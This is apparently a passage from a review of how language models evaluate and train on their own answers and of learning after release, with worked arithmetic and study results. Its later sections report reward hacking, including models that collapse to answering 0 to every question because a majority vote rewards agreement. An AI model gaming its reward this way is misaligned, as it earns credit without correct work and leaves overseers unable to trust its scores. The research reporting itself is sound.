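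Several systems try to improve the judge as well. Meta-Rewarding has the model compare its own judgements and trains it on the results. This resembles Wiener's second figure of merit, but does not use wins and losses as his did. Self-Taught Evaluators starts from instructions written by people and, for each one, constructs a good response and a deliberately worse one. The intended verdict is known in advance, so training keeps only the judgements that agree with it. According to the survey, many of these methods still depend on people for the initial training, the instructions or the format of the judgement.

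Judging completed actions raises a further problem, because the record may include the agent's own claim that it succeeded. ZeroGUI, which trains agents to operate computer interfaces, leaves this claim out. It queries a separate model several times about the instructions and screenshots, and credits the agent with success only if all the answers agree. This reduces false credit, but the result still depends on how a model interprets the screenshots.

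### Exercises that a program checks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write and solve its own training problems, and used the programming language Python to check its answers. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output. The model proposes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out one of the three parts from the other two. The table shows how this would work with a program that computes x² + 1.

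| Type of problem | What the model receives | What it must find | What Python checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | the program and the input 3 | the output | the answer equals 10 |
| Abduction | the program and the output 10 | an input | the program turns the answer into 10, so 3 and −3 both pass |
| Induction | the pairs 0→1 and 1→2, with a short description | a program | the answer also gives the hidden pairs 3→10 and 4→17 |

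The induction problem uses hidden pairs to detect programs that fit only the visible ones. For example, the program x + 1 gives the right results for 0 and 1 but fails for 3.

Before accepting a problem, the system checks that the program runs without an error, uses no packages from a list of those that could damage the computer's environment, and gives the same output when run twice. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the model could have started without it.

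The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, with penalties of −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. The reward for proposing a problem depends on how often the same model can solve it. If s is the share of successful attempts,

proposer's reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s is 0 or 1.

If the model attempts a problem eight times, the proposer receives a reward of 0.25 when the model solves it six times, 0.75 when it solves it twice, and zero when it always or never solves it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but their formula gives the highest reward, 0.875, for a problem that the model solves only once.

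Python checks the model's answers, and this check is external because the model cannot change what Python computes. The choice of problems is a form of self-evaluation because it depends on the model's own success rate, and Python has no test for whether a problem is worth learning from. The description that accompanies an induction problem is also unconstrained, so a confusing one could lower the success rate and raise the proposer's reward, as long as the solver still sometimes succeeded.

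A system of this kind would evaluate itself almost entirely if it didn't have the program that checks answers. R-Zero, a method in He and colleagues' review, comes close to this. It rewards the proposer for problems that leave the solver about 50% confident, and it treats the majority answer as correct.

### Does the model know when it is right?

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers. When a calibrated system assigns a confidence of 0.8 to a set of answers, 80% of them are right. If only 60% are right, the system is overconfident by 0.2. A calibrated score can still be uninformative. A model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its score cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

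Most of the scores in this section are not probabilities of being right. Jin and colleagues measured an average self-certainty of 23.8 near the start of training, which cannot be read directly as a success rate. Low entropy means that the words were predictable to the model, and Yang and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability of correctness without further calibration. That calibration needs questions with known answers, because a model's confidence alone does not show how often its confident answers are wrong.

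A vote share looks more like a probability, but it can be too low or too high. When Zuo and colleagues began training the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME, the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the samples but was correct for 37% of the questions, so the vote share was too low. He and colleagues collected 32 problems on which a smaller model mostly settled on a wrong answer that had more than 40% of the votes among 64 samples. They deliberately selected these problems from about 17,000, so the result shows that strong agreement on a wrong answer occurs, but not how often.

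For confidence scores, the 2025 and 2026 studies mostly measured how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. One statistic for this is the rank-biserial correlation. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and let W be the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence and L the number in which the wrong one does. Leaving ties aside, the correlation is

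r = (W − L)/(W + L).

This measure has the same form as Samuel's measure of agreement with the masters' moves. It is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0 if the score carries no information about which answers are right.

Studies of mathematics and programming disagree about whether training a model on its own self-certainty makes its confidence a better guide to correctness. In the Intuitor study, right answers to 500 mathematics problems had higher self-certainty than wrong ones. The separation was clearest in the model trained on self-certainty and less clear in one trained on known correct answers. Jin and colleagues found the reverse on programming problems. After 105 updates, training on self-certainty had raised confidence in right and wrong programs alike, so the two groups' confidence scores overlapped more. The model trained on test results kept a stronger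 link between confidence and correctness on all four confidence measures in the study.

The two studies differ in subject, starting model and length of training, so it is unclear which difference matters most. The models were also small, with 3 billion parameters or fewer in most experiments, and much larger ones may judge their own answers better or worse. Both results are also hard to apply to training, because the studies pooled answers to different problems, so a score could do well by being high on easy problems and low on hard ones. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, where distinguishing easy problems from hard ones doesn't help.

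Training can improve calibration if correct answers are available. Yang and colleagues list several methods that combine confidence with an external verdict. One of them, ACE, penalises errors more when the model is overconfident. These methods use confidence to refine a check against known answers, whereas Intuitor uses confidence instead of such a check.

### When judging is more reliable than answering

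Self-evaluation can improve a model only if its judgements contain information that its ordinary answers do not. Suppose that a fraction a of a model's answers are right, and that its judge accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The share of right answers among those it accepts is

a t / (a t + (1 − a) f).

The share of right answers is higher among accepted answers than among all answers exactly when the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If 40% of the answers are right and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, then 73% of the accepted answers are right, and learning from them should help. If the judge accepts 90% of both, the share stays at 40%. If it scores a common mistake highly and so accepts 50% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, the share falls to 29%.

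A judge can have high accuracy and still be useless. On a test where 10% of the answers are right, a judge that rejects everything is correct 90% of the time, but it gives every answer the same reward, so it provides no learning signal for GRPO. People often simplify the condition to say that judging must be more reliable than answering, but "reliable" can't just mean accurate here.

The same caution applies to a result in *TTRL*. The vote found the right answer to only 37% of the AIME questions at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When the wrong answers are scattered, most differ from the pseudo-label even if it is also wrong, so they correctly receive 0. Suppose that eight samples give one wrong answer twice and six other wrong answers once each. Six of the eight rewards are correct, but the two samples that training encourages are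 both wrong. Before training, the model solved about 13% of AIME questions in a single attempt, so a rule that gave every answer 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time, which makes 92% only a modest improvement.

A single attempt was right about 13% of the time, while the most frequent answer was right 37% of the time. This difference is better evidence that the vote helped. The vote gained its advantage by using more computation on the same question, much as Samuel's program got a better score by looking further ahead. The advantage shrinks as the model learns to give the majority answer every time, but Zuo and colleagues argue that it can also be renewed, because the votes become more accurate as the model improves.

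In other tasks, the problem itself makes an answer easier to check than to find. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player must combine given numbers to reach a target. Four different numbers can form 7,680 expressions that use each number once, counting the order of the numbers, the choice among the four operations and the placing of brackets. Checking a proposed solution takes three operations. Similarly, a formal proof may be hard to find, but a proof checker can verify it quickly. Checking a remembered fact may offer no such advantage. If a model has the wrong date for a battle, rereading its answer gives it no new evidence.

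He et al. tested self-judgement by having two small models solve Countdown puzzles and then decide, in response to a second prompt, whether each solution was correct. These verdicts were a better reward than trajectory entropy. The researchers class the method as external because it exploits the ease of checking solutions, but the model still produces the verdicts, and training can change how it does so. Reward accuracy dropped at around update 200 and then recovered to more than 0.5. A base model learned successfully with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt, while an instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. The ease of checking therefore helps only if the model can check reliably.

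When the judge has little information of its own, training mostly strengthens the model's existing tendencies. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with trajectory entropy as the reward. On 22 of the problems, the model's first choice stayed right or wrong, and its confidence in that choice grew. Of the remaining three, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

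## What does a system gain by learning after release?

Learning after release can help a system adapt to conditions that have changed since its training. It can also make the system more reliable at tasks it handled badly from the start, and most published measurements are of this second kind of gain.

### Why a frozen model ages

A frozen model can become less accurate because its inputs change. A robot may practise for millions of steps and still be unprepared for different lighting or an object lighter than expected. NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) gives this example in describing a robot model that adapts while it plans.

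The right answers can change too, and some were never in the training data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that finished training in January. Its training didn't cover libraries (collections of ready-made code) released in March or a particular team's coding conventions, and it repeats the same mistake in that team's code however often somebody corrects it.

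A system cannot fix all of its outdated or missing knowledge by scoring its own answers. Suppose the developers of a library rename a function in March, and a model trained in January writes the old name in all eight of its samples. A majority vote then rewards all eight equally, so training changes nothing. Running the program would expose the mistake, because the old name now causes an error. A team's file-naming convention is harder to discover. The program runs no matter what name the model gives a file, so the system needs a correction from the team or access to its existing files.

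### An inspection camera in dimmer light

Factory conditions change often enough for companies to sell software that adapts to them. For example, MVTec Software has developed a continual-learning feature for changing production environments, according to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026).

Suppose the camera measures the brightness of metal parts and accepts any part above a threshold of 60. Good parts have an average brightness of 70 and scratched ones 50. Brightness in each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and half of the parts are scratched. The camera then classifies 98% of the parts correctly. When an ageing lamp lowers every reading by 15 points, the frozen camera still rejects the scratched parts, but it now accepts only 16% of the good ones.

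An adaptive camera could set its threshold to the average brightness of recent parts. In the dimmer light this average is 45, halfway between the two groups, so the camera recovers its accuracy without anyone labelling a part.

| Conditions | Average brightness, good and scratched | Threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original light | 70 and 50 | 60 | 98% |
| Dimmer light, frozen camera | 55 and 35 | 60 | 58% |
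| Dimmer light, adaptive camera | 55 and 35 | 45 | 98% |
| Original light, 90% good parts, adaptive camera | 70 and 50 | 68 | 69% |

The last row shows what happens if the lamp is fine but the factory starts making better parts. The average rises to 68 because fewer parts are scratched, and the camera begins to reject about a third of the good parts. A frozen camera would have stayed at 98%. Adaptation helps only when the system's built-in assumption about what has changed is correct. The assumption built into this camera is that any change in the average comes from the light.

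### Gains on mathematics tests

The best-known gains from self-evaluation come from TTRL, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote. Zuo and colleagues reported these results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the percentage of single attempts that were correct. AMC is another school mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

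| Test | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | +27.3 |
| AMC | 35.6 | 68.1 | +32.5 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 | +36.7 |
| GPQA | 29.1 | 27.7 | −1.4 |

The AIME result is a relative gain of about 211%, from about four right answers to about twelve on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each test's questions, without the answers. This matches the intended use, in which a system adapts to the questions in front of it, although it would be cheating in an ordinary exam. Training on one test also raised the model's scores on the others.

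The untrained model is the easiest baseline to beat. Its majority vote is a stricter one, because the vote supplies the pseudo-labels and might seem to limit what the model can learn from them. On AMC, a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters scored more than 20 points above its starting vote after training, with only one attempt per question. On AIME 2024, the margin for the 7-billion-parameter model looks much narrower, since the first vote was right on 37% of the questions and the trained model on 40.2%, a difference of about one question. Zuo and colleagues also trained the model on the MATH-500 questions with the correct answers, and TTRL came close to that result without using the answers.

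Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on each. At the easiest level, its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% and its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Before training, the model had scored lower on the easiest problems than on those of medium difficulty (36.3%), so difficulty cannot explain all its errors. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, and the model probably learned in part to finish within that limit. At the hardest level, its accuracy rose by only 16.8 points, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to a lack of prior knowledge.

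Prior knowledge also seems to have mattered more than size. Qwen2.5-32B, a general model more than four times as large as the mathematical one, reached only 24.0% on AIME 2024. Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero. All of these are small open models, and the tests are now too easy for leading systems. The results show how much a weak model can gain from its own votes, but not how much a strong one would.

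### Medical images

Votes work less well when the same answer can take many forms. *Med-Evo* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to questions about medical images. The system samples 32 answers to each question, and a separate program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system averages these lists and uses the answer closest to the average as the pseudo-label. For open-ended questions, the reward weights an exact match with the pseudo-label at 0.85, shared words at 0.05 and similarity of meaning at 0.10. For closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, only an exact match counts.

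Xu and colleagues tested two models, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters and the medical model MedVLM-R1. They trained them on the test questions without the answers, as Zuo and colleagues had done. The table gives the accuracy on closed questions, in per cent.

| Model and test | Untrained | TTRL | Med-Evo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, SLAKE | 68.7 | 72.7 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, VQA-Rad | 68.5 | 68.1 | 69.3 |
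| Qwen2.5-VL, VQA-Med | 56.9 | 56.0 | 57.8 |
| MedVLM-R1, SLAKE | 61.4 | 71.3 | 71.6 |
| MedVLM-R1, VQA-Rad | 49.0 | 57.4 | 61.8 |
| MedVLM-R1, VQA-Med | 44.0 | 38.5 | 48.6 |

Med-Evo improved on the untrained model in every row, but TTRL lowered accuracy in three of the six. The size of Med-Evo's gain also depended heavily on the test. For Qwen2.5-VL, it was 10 points on SLAKE and about one point on VQA-Rad and VQA-Med. The percentages are consistent with about 250 closed questions in VQA-Rad and 110 in VQA-Med, which would make the one-point gains two questions and one question, respectively. Xu and colleagues compared Med-Evo with the untrained model, TTRL and two other methods that need no labels, but not with a model trained on correct answers. Their results therefore do not show how much accuracy a hospital would give up by training without correct answers.

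### Learning through stored notes

A coding assistant can stop repeating CodeBot's mistake without any change to its weights. If a user tells it that the team keeps its tests in a folder called "checks", the system can save this as a note and retrieve it in later sessions, so that the model can follow it.

Corrections can make a large difference. Suppose the assistant completes 80% of its tasks correctly when it knows the relevant conventions, but fails the 30% of tasks that depend on a convention it doesn't know. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. If the team has explained all its conventions and the assistant retrieves the right note nine times out of ten, its accuracy rises to 0.56 + (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8), or about 78%. The gap to 80% comes from failed retrieval.

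Notes are also easier to undo than changes to the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that people can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

### New ability or better use of an old one?

TTRL's gains could mean that the model has learned new mathematics. They could also mean that it now regularly produces solutions it used to find only occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. A common way to distinguish the two is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p,

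pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises the success rate per attempt (pass@1) from 5% to 60%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts (pass@64) rises only from 96% to nearly 100%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) interprets such a result as a shift of probability towards solutions the model could already produce. If the model becomes able to solve problems that it previously could not solve in the same large number of attempts, it has gained something new.

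Most of this research concerns reinforcement learning with correct answers, which gives a model more information than its own votes do. The gains still look mostly like sharpening. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. This test may overstate what the model could do, since an attempt can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. A longer training run of 2,000 steps in the same study did produce what the paper calls a modest genuine gain in reasoning, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

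Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with the models they started from and divided each change in score into three parts:

- finishing, or reaching an answer before the token limit;
- reliability, or being right more often once finished;
- reach, or solving problems that the original model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse.

With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. On problems where the trained models did better at the lower limit, they scored 68% and the original models scored 44%. When Yang let the original models write up to about 64,000 tokens, they reached 80% on those problems. Where the original model already had enough tokens, the gain was mainly in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

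If training mostly brings out existing abilities, a small intervention might do the same. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that setting only the first two tokens of a response can bring an untrained model's reasoning close to that of its trained counterpart. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives "Alright" as an example of an effective opening, but says researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities.

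The argument that training can produce new ability is that standard training wastes the problems from which a model could learn most. If all the model's attempts at a hard problem fail, they get the same reward, and GRPO has nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* therefore argues for a curriculum that lets the model work up to problems it could not solve before. Yang offers some evidence that extra help during training may not add much, since two released models whose developers had supplied such help gained at most 1.8 points in reach.

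Self-computed rewards have an additional limit. He and colleagues worked out what majority voting does to p, the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If training fully optimised the reward from one vote, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the model as it was before that update. The odds of the majority answer are multiplied by e^(1/β), and every other answer loses probability in proportion. Suppose that this factor is 2, that a wrong answer has the majority with a probability of 0.40, and that the right answer has 0.30. After three such updates the wrong answer has risen to 0.84 and the right one has fallen to 0.08. Real updates go only part of the way, but He and colleagues proved that if the majority answer never changes, its probability approaches 1.

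Training on one problem affects a model's answers to others, so the majority answer can change. This is how TTRL could surpass its own starting majority vote despite the apparent conflict with the proof. He and colleagues trained a model on six problems, one at a time, choosing problems on which the highest-rewarded answer was mostly wrong. The model still learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. Surpassing the starting vote is therefore real progress, but it doesn't establish a new ability, since the right answers may already have been among the losing votes.

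Sharpening is still useful because most users read one answer, not 64. But a model cannot learn from sharpening that a function has a new name. It needs outside information for that, such as a document, a failed run or a user's correction.

Outside information can also guide more direct changes to the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its weights and its graded answers on practice problems. It wrote code to change some of the weights without the usual training procedure, then tested the results. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. At least part of the gain came from running out of tokens less often. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight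 sessions. Each session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

### What learns from use in late 2026

Learning within a session and through stored memory is already common. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe wide use of memory features such as ChatGPT's memory across sessions and a memory for teams in Anthropic's Claude. They describe changing a model's weights after release as a subject of research.

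The coding company Cursor is an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions to the model's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the reactions into rewards and calculates new weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no significant deterioration. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. It had earlier used the technique for another model, Tab.

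In a comparison with live users, the training increased the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and cut the delay before a response by 10.3%. Cursor made these measurements itself, and they record user behavior, which is only indirect evidence that the code was correct. The reward comes from users, so the training is human supervision rather than self-evaluation. It is also a borderline case of continual learning, because each version is frozen until Cursor tests and releases the next one.

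Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a successor to Composer 1.5 that is based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and mentions joint training work with SpaceXAI. xAI's *Composer 2.5* announces that the same model is available in the coding tool Grok Build. But the published results of the five-hour cycle concern Composer 1.5, so they do not show that its successor learns from users in the same way.

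In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models (the most capable ones) and called the prospect still fairly distant. Cursor's system shows that frequent updates from live use are practical in a commercial product, but the general picture had changed little by 27 October, when Google Research's *The sleep framework* described released language models as largely static, with a fixed date after which they know nothing new. The article proposes a "sleep" phase in which a model would absorb new facts into its weights, but this is research, not a product feature. There is no public evidence that any leading laboratory continuously updates the weights of its main models from use, though outsiders would find it hard to tell because developers disclose little about how often they change the models they serve.

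## When does a system's own score stop tracking correctness?

A self-computed score stops tracking correctness when training can raise it more easily by making a model's answers consistent with each other than by making them correct. Early in training, the same changes often do both, which is how models can improve without an answer key. In longer runs, several research groups found that the score rose while accuracy fell, in some cases to zero. These groups used small open models and tested them mostly on mathematics, where the score is easy to compare with actual correctness.

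### The arithmetic of agreement

In the earlier example with two possible answers, a vote among five samples was right 68% of the time for a model that was right 60% of the time, and 32% of the time for one that was right 40% of the time. These figures follow from a general formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). For five samples, each independently right with probability p, it becomes

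P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

Training on the vote then strengthens whichever answer won. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the old probabilities:

objective = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_old(y)).

Here π(y) is the new probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best π, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_old(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

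new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

For a majority vote, this is the sharpening update described earlier. With β = 1, it multiplies the majority answer's probability by e (about 2.72) before rescaling, so a probability of 0.60 rises to 1.63/(1.63 + 0.40) ≈ 0.80.

| | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the majority answer is right | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
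| Accuracy if the majority answer is wrong | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Average reward in both cases | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The reward rises by the same amount whether the model is becoming more or less likely to give the right answer. These figures assume fully optimised updates and a stable majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) likewise concludes that the most likely answer's probability approaches 1. If that answer is wrong, the paper calls the result reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

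Confidence scores have a similar effect. Suppose that each answer is a single token and the reward is the logarithm of its old probability. With β = 1, the update multiplies each probability p by exp(ln p) = p, which squares it, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If there are two possible answers and the favoured one starts at 0.60, its probability rises to 0.69 after one update and 0.84 after two, whether or not it is correct.

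### An error that more votes cannot remove

Taking more samples seems an obvious remedy for bad votes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed why it fixes only part of the problem. They divided the error of a vote between two sources:

- Population-majority bias, B, is 1 if the answer the model would give most often in an unlimited number of samples is wrong, and 0 if it is right.
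- Finite-rollout variation, V, is the chance that the samples actually drawn favour a different answer from that long-run favourite.

With two possible answers, the chance that the vote is wrong is

U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

If the long-run favourite is right, the error is V. If the favourite is wrong, the error is 1 − V, because only an unrepresentative set of samples can then give the right label. Wang and colleagues proved that V is at most exp(−2m(p − ½)²) for m samples, so it shrinks quickly as m grows. The exact errors for the two models in the example are as follows.

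| Samples | Error if p = 0.6 | Error if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

As the system takes more samples per question, the share of wrong labels therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is wrong. If that answer is wrong on 30% of questions, about 30% of the labels will be wrong even with a very large number of samples.

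The system generally cannot tell which questions its most common answer gets wrong. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times, giving 42 in 60 samples and 36 in the other 40. It would produce the same samples whether the right answer were 42 or 36, so no statistic calculated from them can distinguish the two cases. A developer may assume that strong agreement usually indicates a right answer. That is reasonable on many subjects, but testing it requires questions with known answers.

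### Early gains and later losses

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed several models as they trained on 7,500 mathematics problems with a confidence score as the only reward. Each update used 128 problems, with eight solutions generated for each. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, in per cent, when the reward was self-certainty.

| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
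|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

The first two models gained accuracy for about 20 updates but had fallen below their starting points by update 60. Qwen3-4B and the instruction-tuned model lost accuracy from the beginning. Only the mathematical model was still improving at the end. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its knowledge of the subject, though 80 updates are too few to rule out a later decline.

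Much of the early gain was a matter of format. An answer counts on this test only if the model presents it in the required way. At the start, Qwen2.5-3B reached the right answer to 291 problems but presented only 260 of them correctly. After 20 updates it presented 288 out of 289 correctly, so its test score rose although it solved two fewer problems. After 40 updates it had 261 right answers. (The text of *No Free Lunch* gives 235, but in the paper's own breakdown that is the number of wrong ones.)

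Zhang and colleagues think the reward first reduces excessive doubt and then useful doubt. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the product of eight sines in about 2,900 tokens, then kept checking until it reached the length limit without giving its answer. After 40 updates with token entropy as the reward, it finished the same problem correctly. After 80 updates, it added 5, 7, −12, −8 and −5 in a polynomial problem, got −5 instead of −13, and gave the result without checking. When self-certainty was the reward instead, the same model used words such as "but", "wait" and "check" more than a third less often in its answers.

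The pattern is similar in programming. Jin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems and compared four confidence scores with a reward based on running tests. The model trained on token entropy solved 16.6% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, after 30 updates, while the one trained on test results needed 100 updates to reach 15.4%. But none of the models trained on confidence scores improved on its early peak, and the one trained on self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by update 200. Between updates 10 and 100, the average answer from the models trained on confidence scores shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. The model trained on test results still averaged about 5,300 tokens at update 100. Switching from self-certainty to test results partway through training brought no significant advantage over using test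 results from the start.

He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the strength of the penalty for five self-computed scores. Nearly every setting ended in decline. Combining the most stable settings delayed the decline to about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

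### Which score lasts longest?

The scores fail in different ways. In the comparison by He and colleagues, majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because that score favours brevity. Rewarding low average entropy made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict and lowers the average.

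These results support Zhao and colleagues' choice of self-certainty as the score for Intuitor. In their experiments, training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with this score also raised its LiveCodeBench result by a relative 65%, while training with known answers did not improve it. But when Zhao and colleagues trained directly on programming problems, they stopped after 50 updates, before the point where Jin and colleagues' longer runs had deteriorated badly.

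Other comparisons favour entropy. In *No Free Lunch*, training Qwen3-4B on token entropy raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 59.1% to 78.8% after 80 updates, whereas self-certainty lowered it to 52.2%. On the harder AIME 2025, accuracy in the same token-entropy run rose from 50.0% to 61.5% after 20 updates and then fell to 30.8%. With Qwen2.5-3B, training on either entropy score broke down completely within 40 updates. No score was consistently better, and a developer who checked only MATH-500 would have missed the loss on AIME.

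The starting model matters at least as much as the score. He et al. trained four models on majority votes and tracked reward accuracy, the share of rewards that agree with the known answers. Reward accuracy fell to nearly zero by update 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by update 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. However, this last model's programs shrank sharply under confidence scores in the study by Jin et al., so a model that lasts on one task and score may not last on another.

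He and colleagues suggest using the number of updates before reward accuracy falls below 1% to predict how much a model would gain from training with known answers. Across seven models, those that took more updates to fall below 1% gained more. Calculating reward accuracy as they define it requires known answers, although they present the measure as needing none.

### The same answer to every question

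Majority voting can fail more completely than the two-answer arithmetic suggests. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own votes, with 16 problems per update and 32 samples per problem. At its peak, the model's accuracy on three competition tests was roughly double its starting level. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. At the same point, the reward and the model's distance from its original probabilities both jumped. The model then wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

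*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clear example. After 846 updates on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0. All its samples agreed on 0 for each question, so both answers earned the full reward.

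If a model tries to solve each problem and on average 60% of its samples agree with the majority answer, its average reward is 0.6, whereas a model that always answers 0 earns 1 on every problem. In the two-answer arithmetic, each question keeps its first majority answer, so a model whose majorities were right on 70% of questions would end with 70% right. Here the majority changes to an answer the model can give to any question, and accuracy can fall almost to zero. Samuel's useless polynomial of unchanging terms would have satisfied his program's learning rule in much the same way.

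This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Self-certainty had proved useful for picking the best of several finished answers. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that using it as a reward assumes it will stay informative while training changes the model. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Intuitor's reward, self-certainty rose while both models' accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero.

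Lu and colleagues also tried rewarding confidence in only some of an answer's tokens. When they rewarded the most confident tenth, accuracy rose quickly but later fell by a large amount. Rewarding the least confident tenth preserved more of the early improvement, and accuracy ended at about 60%. Averaging confidence over all the tokens hides this difference.

### Why small sets of questions are safer

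The TTRL experiments avoided collapse even though they used the same kind of vote, probably because of the number of problems. He and colleagues trained a model for 600 updates on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward rose while correctness fell. They repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems three times each, and each size gave the same outcome every time.

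Shafayat and colleagues suggest a mechanism. On a small set of questions, the model soon gives one answer to each. All its samples for a question then get the same reward, so training no longer changes the model. On a large set, the model keeps meeting new questions on which its samples still disagree, and training on each one rewards it for becoming more uniform in general.

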